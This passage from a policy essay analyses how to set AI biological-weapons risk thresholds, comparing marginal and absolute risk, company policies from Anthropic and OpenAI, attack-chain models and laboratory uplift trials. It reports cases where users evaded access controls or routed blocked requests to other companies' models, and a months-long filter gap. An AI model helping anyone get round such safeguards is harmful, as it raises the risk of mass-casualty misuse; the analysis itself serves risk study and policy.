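The expected number of successful attacks can rise even as each attack becomes less likely to succeed, if the number of attackers grows fast enough. In the row of the table where m is 2, suppose the model becomes so easy to obtain that ten people attack when the defender is at 120, a hundred when it is at 240 and a thousand when it is at 480. The expected number of successful attacks then rises from 2 to about 6 and then to about 15. Once the defender is well ahead, each further doubling of d divides p by nearly four, so the expected number of successes rises whenever the number of attackers more than quadruples in the meantime. Lohn and Jackson raise a related worry about phishing, that automation would make it worthwhile to attack organisations that were previously too obscure to target.

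The defence also has to be in use. In the formula, d is the capability of the defences an attacker meets, which may be much lower than that of the best model in a company's data centre. If half of all hospitals have defences at 480 and the other half are still at 120, an attack on a random hospital has about an 11% chance of success. An attacker who can tell which hospitals are behind has a 20% chance, as if nobody had upgraded. Such delays are common in computer security. Lohn and Jackson estimate that after a hundred days, only about half of all machines have been repaired against half of all known flaws. Toner therefore treats defence with newer models as only part of the work needed during an adaptation buffer, and wants new capabilities built into widely used defensive software before attackers can get hold of them.

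Finally, defenders must be able to counter the attack. Someone breaking into a network faces opposition at almost every step, but someone growing a virus in a private laboratory faces none while doing it. A better AI model helps defenders against the virus only if it improves what they do before or afterwards, such as screening orders or treating the sick.

Even where defence is possible, the defender may be at a disadvantage. Jia and colleagues allow for this by giving one side's effort more weight. If the attacker's term in the ratio contest counts a hundred times as much as the defender's and m is 2, the defender needs ten times the attacker's capability to have an even chance. A lead of one or two generations of models might or might not be that large. Pilz and colleagues, citing work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, note that the balance between attack and defence varies widely among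 military technologies. They single out biotechnology as a field that may favour attackers so heavily that the spread of models in it poses an unacceptable risk, even while the leaders keep their advantage.

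## The view that a model's danger is what it adds to what is already available

Someone who wants to make a pathogen can already consult textbooks, scientific papers, search engines and older AI models. On a third view, a new model is dangerous only to the extent that it lets such a person do more than they could with these sources. This added danger is called its marginal risk. If novices with the model succeed no more often than novices without it, and the model doesn't lead more of them to try, its marginal risk is zero, no matter how much information about viruses it can provide or how close it is to the frontier.

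Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined the marginal risk of open-weight models as the increase in risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already made possible. In their six-step procedure, an analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that already exist, gives evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They assessed published studies of misuse against these steps and found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk.

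The comparison keeps evaluators from crediting a model with what people could do without it. Suppose that 30% of novices who use a model can write a sound plan for growing a virus. That is alarming if only 5% can do so without it. If 28% can do so with a search engine and a textbook, the model has added two percentage points, and if 29.5% can do so with another model that anyone can download, the first model has added half a point. A demonstration in which a chatbot answers dangerous questions correctly can't distinguish these cases, because it has no comparison group.

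In its draft guidelines on misuse, NIST also tells developers to consider what people could do with existing tools and models. A developer who withholds a model that adds nothing to those capabilities keeps it from students and vaccine researchers without making anyone safer.

The information a model adds is only part of its marginal risk. A model that provides no more information than a good textbook could still add to the danger if its ease of use leads more people to attempt an attack.

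The choice of baseline also matters, and company policies use two kinds. A moving baseline includes everything available on the day of the decision, even a model released the week before, while a frozen baseline includes only what was available at some earlier date.

### Frozen baselines in company thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current when Anthropic last updated its list in early December. Its two weapons thresholds both describe fixed capabilities. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

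The second threshold concerns new kinds of weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. It assumes a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that holds such a team back, so that the team could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote to "otherwise", Anthropic gives the example of a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023".

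The footnote fixes the comparison at 2023. Without it, once one model had met the threshold, later models might not. If a model released in 2026 let teams manage without the specialists, teams in 2027 would already be able to do without them, so a model released that year would replace nobody, even if it was more capable. Compared with what teams needed in 2023, the later model would still meet the threshold.

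The first threshold has no such date, although "significantly help" also implies a comparison. One of the trials behind the assessments in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, compared people who used a Claude model with people who had the internet but none of Anthropic's models. That baseline changes over time because the internet improves, and it includes other companies' models unless the testers exclude them.

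OpenAI uses an earlier baseline. It measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, and it gives that year as an example when deciding which kinds of danger to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning that the outcome could not be achieved at that scale, at that cost or by those attackers with existing tools and no frontier AI. Because the comparison excludes frontier AI, a danger can still count as net new if earlier frontier models already made it possible.

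OpenAI's "High" level covers models that significantly increase an existing danger. Its "Critical" level covers models that could create an unprecedented kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. Neither level rises when a competitor releases a better model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The announcement did not compare Astra with competitors' models. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework that defines these levels, so the levels or their rules may change.

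Frozen baselines become harder to use as they age. A tester in 2026 can't recreate the tools of 2021 just by giving a comparison group a search engine, because search engines now return answers written by AI. Laboratory equipment has also changed, so if novices with a model do better than novices did in 2021, better equipment may explain part of the improvement. To find out how much, the tester has to keep everything except the AI the same.

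### When a competitor takes less care

Both companies use a moving baseline to decide how much protection a dangerous model needs. This is a change for Anthropic, whose *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to "keep risks below acceptable levels". That commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a list of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

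Anthropic describes the old promise as one about "absolute risk levels", meaning the risk left once safeguards are in place. An absolute threshold concerns what a model can do, so a model far above the threshold can still pose little absolute risk if its safeguards work.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that society's risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused development to build safeguards while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

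For known weapons, the change has made little difference so far. Anthropic still plans to keep its present protections or better ones, whatever others do, and expects them to meet its own recommendation for the industry. Its plans for itself and its recommendation for the industry differ at the second threshold. It recommends protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, with security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, extended to more uses of the model. Anthropic said in its February report that its security should stop most attackers from stealing a model, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

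The policy also contains a procedure for defending a decision by pointing to competitors. Anthropic calls this "marginal risk analysis" and defines it as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because of such an argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its judgement, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

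The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the risk report by themselves. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too. These rules make it harder to use a competitor's carelessness as an excuse, though everyone who must approve the report is part of Anthropic's own governance.

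In February, Anthropic did not need the argument, because it rated both its contribution to the risk from known weapons and the absolute risk as "very low but not negligible". It defined absolute risk as the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Its August assessment was less favourable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had discovered a gap in its safeguards that lasted eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) gives the new rating as low but not negligible and reports that the company worried most that there might be other gaps like it. Turning off a filter does not make a model more capable, so a capability threshold can't detect this kind of failure.

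OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability of that kind and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

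The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but still allows it to lower its safeguards almost to that developer's level. If several companies had the same clause, one reckless release could lead all of them to loosen their requirements. Each would remain a little more protective than the company that made the release, and each could truthfully say that attackers had an easier option elsewhere.

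In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep, but worried that others would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives the personal view of someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, which would make the old promise less firm than many readers supposed.

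Anthropic has also made a few promises that become stricter when competitors take safety seriously. If it had a clear lead, or if all its main competitors could show strong safety measures, it would delay its own models until it met a high standard. These promises apply only to models that can automate AI research, so reaching a weapons threshold alone would not trigger them. Its promise on misuse is weaker. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release.

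### A release that passed both tests

In August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI assessed it against both a fixed level and a moving baseline. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how dangerous someone could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. Even in this worst case, it performed less well than o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the fixed level, called High, in both fields. Compared with the moving baseline of other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

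The first comparison is an indirect test against a fixed level, because the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High rests on its being weaker than another model that was below High. The second is a marginal test, which measures what gpt-oss adds to the open-weight models of mid-2025. Since gpt-oss passed both, its release does not show which test OpenAI would follow if the results conflicted.

If an open-weight model reached the High level when an equally capable one was already public, a strict marginal test would permit its release, but OpenAI's framework would require safeguards first. The framework's clause on competitors would hardly help, because it is difficult to see how one open-weight model could be more protective than another when anyone can alter either. The two approaches would disagree in the opposite direction about a model that was a large advance on everything public but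 still too weak to help a novice with a pathogen, though that case is less worrying.

The first result is also less reassuring if the researchers' tests missed some of what the model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. If someone later gets gpt-oss to do more than the tests showed, the company can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

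### How small additions build up

gpt-oss may have added a little to what open-weight models could do in biology. The main objection to a moving baseline is that many such additions can make a large one, while no single release ever looks important.

If ten successive releases each improve on what is already available by 10%, the result is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the starting point. The table applies this to an attack that initially has a 1% chance of success and is attempted by forty people each year.

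| After release | Gain over what was available just before | Gain over the starting point | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.0% | 33% |
| First | 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 36% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% | 1.6% | 48% |
| Tenth | 10% | 159% | 2.6% | 65% |

The chance of a successful attack in a given year nearly doubles, yet no single release raises it by as much as four percentage points. If ten companies made the releases, each could accurately report that its own model had added little. A stricter limit on each step would only slow the process. The total doubles by the eighth release with steps of 10%, and by the fifteenth with steps of 5%.

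The problem is less severe if a single obstacle separates failure from success. In the earlier example, a pathogen can be made once a model scores 60. A series of models that started at 25 and improved by 10% each time would reach about 59 with the ninth release and 65 with the tenth. The tenth would look like another ordinary step to a developer who compared only scores, but one who compared the chance of harm would see it jump, and the marginal test would work as intended. The test fails when the danger rises gradually, or when the developer measures scores because the harm is too hard to estimate, as is usual in biology.

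Keeping the baseline fixed removes this difficulty, since the tenth model then counts as 159% above the starting point. OpenAI's clause on competitors is more vulnerable to it, because the company has to judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but the framework gives no date from which to measure the increase. OpenAI could approve several adjustments one at a time, even if it would have rejected them as a single proposal.

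### When an equal model is already public

The reply to this objection is that a developer can decide only whether to release its own model. By the time the tenth model is ready, the other nine are already available. Withholding the tenth would keep an attacker's chance of success at 2.4% instead of letting it rise to 2.6%, and doing so would achieve almost nothing if somebody else has already published an equally good model. The nine earlier releases may have been a mistake, but the tenth developer can't undo them by withholding its model from its customers.

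This reasoning is correct for a single decision if the public model is as useful to an attacker as the new one. Two models with the same test scores can differ in what they cost to run, whether they need special hardware and how much skill they require, so the new one may still attract more attackers.

Whether the other model will stay available also matters. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis counts only risks that other systems pose "unavoidably". That word fits an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded better than it fits a competitor's hosted model, since the competitor could add safeguards or a regulator could require them. A company that assumes every existing model will stay available as it is will underestimate what restraint could achieve.

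The argument is weakest when it relies on models that don't exist yet. If three developers are each about to publish an equally dangerous model, each can reason that the other two will go ahead, so its own release will add nothing. All three then publish, and their marginal risks add up to zero, although together they have created the whole danger. An agreement or law that bound all three would have prevented it, though none of them could have done so alone.

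Releasing a model first adds risk even if a competitor is certain to release an equal one later. In the earlier example, a model that spread widely raised the number of successful attacks from one a decade to eight. If an equal model were due in six months, releasing this one now would mean half a year at the higher rate, or about 0.35 additional attacks. That is far less than the full difference, but it is not negligible if each attack could start a pandemic. How long an equal model usually takes to appear depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

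Much of the disagreement comes from using a baseline that suits one question to answer another.

| Question | What to compare with |
|---|---|
| Would it prevent harm if this developer held this model back? | Whatever would remain available if it did |
| How much have AI models together added to the danger? | The tools that existed before them, such as those of 2021 |
| What would a rule for all developers prevent? | Whatever would remain available if they all obeyed, including models already downloaded |
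| Does society need better defences? | No baseline; the total danger is what counts |

A moving baseline is right for the first question, which a company faces on the day it releases a model. A government that asks the same question about each company in turn may conclude that no restriction is worth imposing, because each model adds so little on its own. If it asks the third question instead, it may find that a single rule would prevent a great deal of harm, at least until people have downloaded a model that makes the rule pointless.

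## The view that model capability alone sets no threshold

Some researchers argue that no level of model capability is dangerous by itself, because a model causes harm only when someone uses it, and a person who wants to use one for a biological attack also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and often other people's help.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Risk also depends on the number of malicious people, their means, their willingness to use a model and society's preparedness. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. Other industries limit the likelihood directly. In US aviation, failures that prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in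 a billion flight hours.

### The chain from intention to attack

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treat a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) lists six steps: forming the intention, choosing a method, obtaining biological data, making the pathogen, testing it and releasing it.

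In Sandberg and Nelson's model, more powerful attackers are more likely to complete each step, but there are far fewer of them. Under the model, if an attack happened, a powerful attacker would probably be responsible, but weak attackers quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. Invented numbers can show why. Suppose that 100,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of completing any step, that ten well-equipped groups each have a 60% chance, and that all of them try once.

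| Number of steps | Expected successes by amateurs | Expected successes by well-equipped groups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.3 |

Doubling the amateurs' chance of completing one step would double their successes, but letting them skip the step would multiply their successes by ten. An AI tool that made a step unnecessary would therefore matter much more than one that made it somewhat easier. According to *Towards Risk Analysis*, no AI tool could reliably make a step unnecessary in early 2024.

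The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest one limits attackers most. As Montague (2023) notes, they warned that one step much harder than the others might overturn their conclusion about which attackers to fear. *Towards Risk Analysis* roughly rates an attacker as likely to succeed at the first three steps and unlikely to succeed at making or testing the pathogen. If these ratings are right, better information helps with the steps at which attackers are already likely to succeed. Raising the chance of success at an easy step from 90% to 100% makes the whole attack only 11% more likely to succeed, whereas raising it from 1% to 10% at a hard step makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed.

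### Access, intent and completion

A shorter version of the chain has three factors:

expected successes = people with access × share who try × chance of completing the remaining steps

In Anterola and colleagues' formula, multiplying the first two factors gives the number of attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people have access to a model and one in 100,000 of them attempts an attack each year, which makes ten attempts a year. Each attempt has a 20% chance of starting from a sound plan, and the attacker has a 10% chance of having the skill to carry it out and a 5% chance of getting the materials. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%, so ten attempts a year produce an average of one success a century.

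| What changes | People with access | Attempts a year | Chance of completion | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 million | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| The model gives every attacker a sound plan | 1 million | 10 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Access grows a hundredfold, but completion is ten times less likely | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Access grows a hundredfold, but materials are a hundred times harder to get | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 |
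| Nobody wants to attack | 100 million | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Nobody can get the materials | 100 million | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

Even perfect planning advice multiplies the danger by only five here, because most attackers would still fail for lack of skill or materials. If nobody attempts an attack, or if a necessary material can't be obtained, the model's capability makes no difference.

But some attacks still succeed when the chance of completion is low. In the third row, attackers fail 9,999 times in 10,000, yet there are ten times as many successes as at the start. If a barrier such as DNA order screening stopped 99% of the people who would otherwise have got the materials, it would only cancel out the growth in access.

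The factors also affect one another. For instance, as access spreads, the last people to gain it may be the least able to complete an attack. *Towards Risk Analysis* adds that a more harmful strain may be harder to obtain and may provoke a stronger public-health response, so an attacker who aims for more damage may have less chance of causing any.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In discussing loss of control, they distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has over the world. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but think society can stop this from producing catastrophic power. On misuse, they argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks.

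Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. An attacker reads public profiles, picks out targets and writes each one a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, in email filters for phishing and in checks on purchases that could help someone make biological weapons. The argument is less convincing where a request is dangerous in almost any context, because a developer can have the model refuse it with little effect on other users.

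*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) applied similar reasoning to the evidence available in December 2024. The few studies that compared chatbot users with people who had only the internet had found no clear advantage for the chatbot users. Nobody had tested whether better information led to success at the later steps, and some estimates suggested that only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials. The paper, whose authors included employees of the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk and called for research on the whole chain of steps.

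That assessment of the models is now out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its 2025 models had clearly tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer say the same of its current models. The case for studying the whole chain still holds, because a model that can help an expert still doesn't provide a laboratory.

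### Whether practical skill is a barrier

The estimate of 30,000 people would mean little if others could easily learn the work. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons think the work is hard to learn because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people learn almost by apprenticeship, and says that having the recipe doesn't mean you can bake a soufflé. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, stresses the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures require.

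Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, gives a historical example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Soviet scientists who had designed an anthrax weapon in Russia sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to the local equipment, expertise and conditions. The whole effort took five years, and the final weapon differed from the original.

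Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such knowledge belongs to teams and organisations as well as to individuals, so no single person can have all of it. An attacker must also fit many stages of work together, and secrecy makes it harder for a group to learn. In her view, AI doesn't remove these difficulties, because it can only give instructions in words. A novice can't tell when the instructions are wrong, and even correct ones need adjusting to each laboratory.

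Scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio replied to arguments of this kind in October 2026. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak and their co-authors say that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They object to treating everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing an unfamiliar failure as one barrier, and estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn:

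| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They cite two figures as evidence that the easier skills are common: US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students enter iGEM, an engineering biology competition, each year. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but deny that every dangerous outcome requires it.

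The two sides are partly describing different tasks. Stepnogorsk was a state factory reproducing a finished weapon, so it is weak evidence about what one person could do in a small laboratory. A biology degree shows that someone can do routine work under good conditions, with colleagues to ask. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about adapting protocols concerns skills that, according to SecureBio's table, take months to years to learn, so the two sides disagree largely about whether an attacker can avoid needing those skills. It also matters whether an AI model can supply the judgement an attacker lacks, which laboratory trials with novices can test more directly than historical cases can.

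SecureBio's reply also makes intent more important. If basic skills are enough and hundreds of thousands of people have them, something other than a lack of skill must explain why biological attacks are rare.

### Who would try

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of biological catastrophes mostly to the limits of technology, and argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause one if they had the means. Endy, by contrast, includes an inherited cultural prohibition on using biology as a weapon among the obstacles.

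The record of attacks can't show whether they are rare because few people try or because most attempts fail, since it reflects both factors together. One success a century could come from ten attempts a year that each have a 0.1% chance, or from one attempt a decade that has a 10% chance. If AI made every attempt succeed, there would be ten attacks a year in the first case and one a decade in the second. People who explain the same record differently should therefore expect very different amounts of harm from the same model.

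Developers can see some of what their users attempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, three involving viruses and two involving venoms or toxins, in which researchers used Claude for biology that could also support weapons development. The users got around controls meant to block access from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and most of the work had links to state or military institutions.

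Anthropic's safeguards had mixed results. In one case, they blocked a platform's requests about making a virus more dangerous, but the platform began passing such requests to other companies' models. In another, they limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which helped mostly with clerical work. A third user got a complete grant application in about an hour because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus. The safeguards did little to hinder the work on venoms and toxins, since the filters are meant to keep novices away from known weapons of mass harm.

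The cases show that trained scientists want frontier models enough to hide who they are, but not that any of them wanted to hurt anyone. Anthropic doesn't claim that any did, and it doesn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar interviewed in Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, said that nobody could determine from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The scientists might have hidden their identities because they were doing secret military work, or merely because they wanted the best tools for their careers. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before publication, took a graver view and called them "chilling" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

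Unlike the novice with a home computer, these researchers already have training, and several appear to have well-equipped laboratories. The main unknown is therefore their intent, which no test of Claude's capabilities could reveal. Even knowing their intentions might not be enough to judge them by. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

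The cases also can't show what share of users try to cause harm, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and can't see what people do with models they run themselves. When Anthropic reviewed thirty days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The venom and toxin cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. Anthropic concluded from them that a filter can't both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, and that the company should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has reason to trust. The blocked requests show that a filter can still keep an expert from getting one model's help, though it can't stop the expert from using a competitor's model.

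### How AI moves the other links

Skill, organisation and materials are separate from a model's capability only as long as the model can't help with them. Two of Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons suggest that it sometimes can. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers in its guided-weapons programmes. The group ran several copies at once to write code, do research and review the code, much as a manager would run a small team. It already had hardware and expertise, but its field test appears to have failed, and within hours it asked Claude why.

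In the other case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to find foreign intermediaries and write quote requests that concealed who would receive the goods. Anthropic found this hard to detect because each request looked ordinary. Both cases show AI helping with steps that sceptics count as obstacles, though neither involved biology, where hands-on work may be harder to automate.

Some of those sceptics accept part of this. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley allows that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan stress materials, equipment and tacit know-how, but concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's effects on the economy.

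In the worked example, giving everyone a sound plan raised the expected number of successes fivefold. If the model also raised the chance of having the skill from 10% to 50%, and the chance of getting the materials from 5% to 10%, the chance of completion would be 5%. Ten attempts a year would then produce an average of one success every two years instead of one a century.

A capability threshold can therefore be set, but only for a particular set of circumstances. If society would tolerate one successful attempt a century, each attempt could have a 0.1% chance of success with ten attempts a year, but only a 0.001% chance with a thousand. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because capabilities are much easier to measure than risk.

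## Whether a fixed level exists for biological weapons: what the uplift trials show

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached a capability threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The absolute view requires a higher level, at which a model's help is enough for such a person to succeed. In the largest laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI completed the work no more often than novices without it.

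An uplift trial compares people who can use an AI model with similar people who can't. In the early trials, participants produced written plans. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and one of two chatbots. Compared with plans made without AI, those made with one chatbot scored slightly lower and those made with the other scored slightly higher, but both differences could have been due to chance. The chatbots' refusals also hindered participants. That year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy scores with GPT-4 were 0.88 points out of ten higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but these differences could also have been due to chance.

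Such trials remained rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic, though it omitted OpenAI's trial from the year before. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

### Novices in a laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical ability in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions.

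The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

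Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew the cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew the cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

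Only the difference among regular attenders was statistically significant. It is weak evidence by itself, because researchers who compare two groups on several tasks will sometimes find a significant difference by chance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely, though they put the chance of at least some benefit at about 85%. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. At 21 of the 22 stages tracked across four of the tasks, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached that stage.

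The main result is only partly reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the real rates were so low that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They would probably have noticed the effect that experts expected, however. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the outcome. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, about five times the actual figure. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

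The trial may make AI look more useful than it would be in a real attempt, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and the researchers simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into one project. Other differences may have the opposite effect. Before the trial began, Ho and Berg (2025) had noted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a real attacker might have more time and determination than a study volunteer. Participants also couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help.

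### Bad advice or unskilled hands

More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. This fits the claim by SecureBio's Jia and colleagues that people can pick up basic manual skills fairly quickly. Far more people failed at assembling the DNA and at producing the virus.

The DNA task at first seemed to support the view that hands-on skill is the main barrier. In the AI group, 60 people asked for materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 ended up with the right DNA. The other 44 had apparently failed at the lab work.

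In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many participants had asked for the right pieces of DNA along with several wrong ones, and 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who had started from a plan that could work, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41% instead of 21%.

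Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, since the answer follows from the sequences, but the models often got it wrong. If all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% had then managed the bench work, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the trial can't be read as a measurement of how much a lack of manual skill limits novices who have good instructions.

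Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial might find more uplift. This inference from the transcripts is reasonable, but it assumes novices would follow the better advice correctly, which only a new trial could establish.

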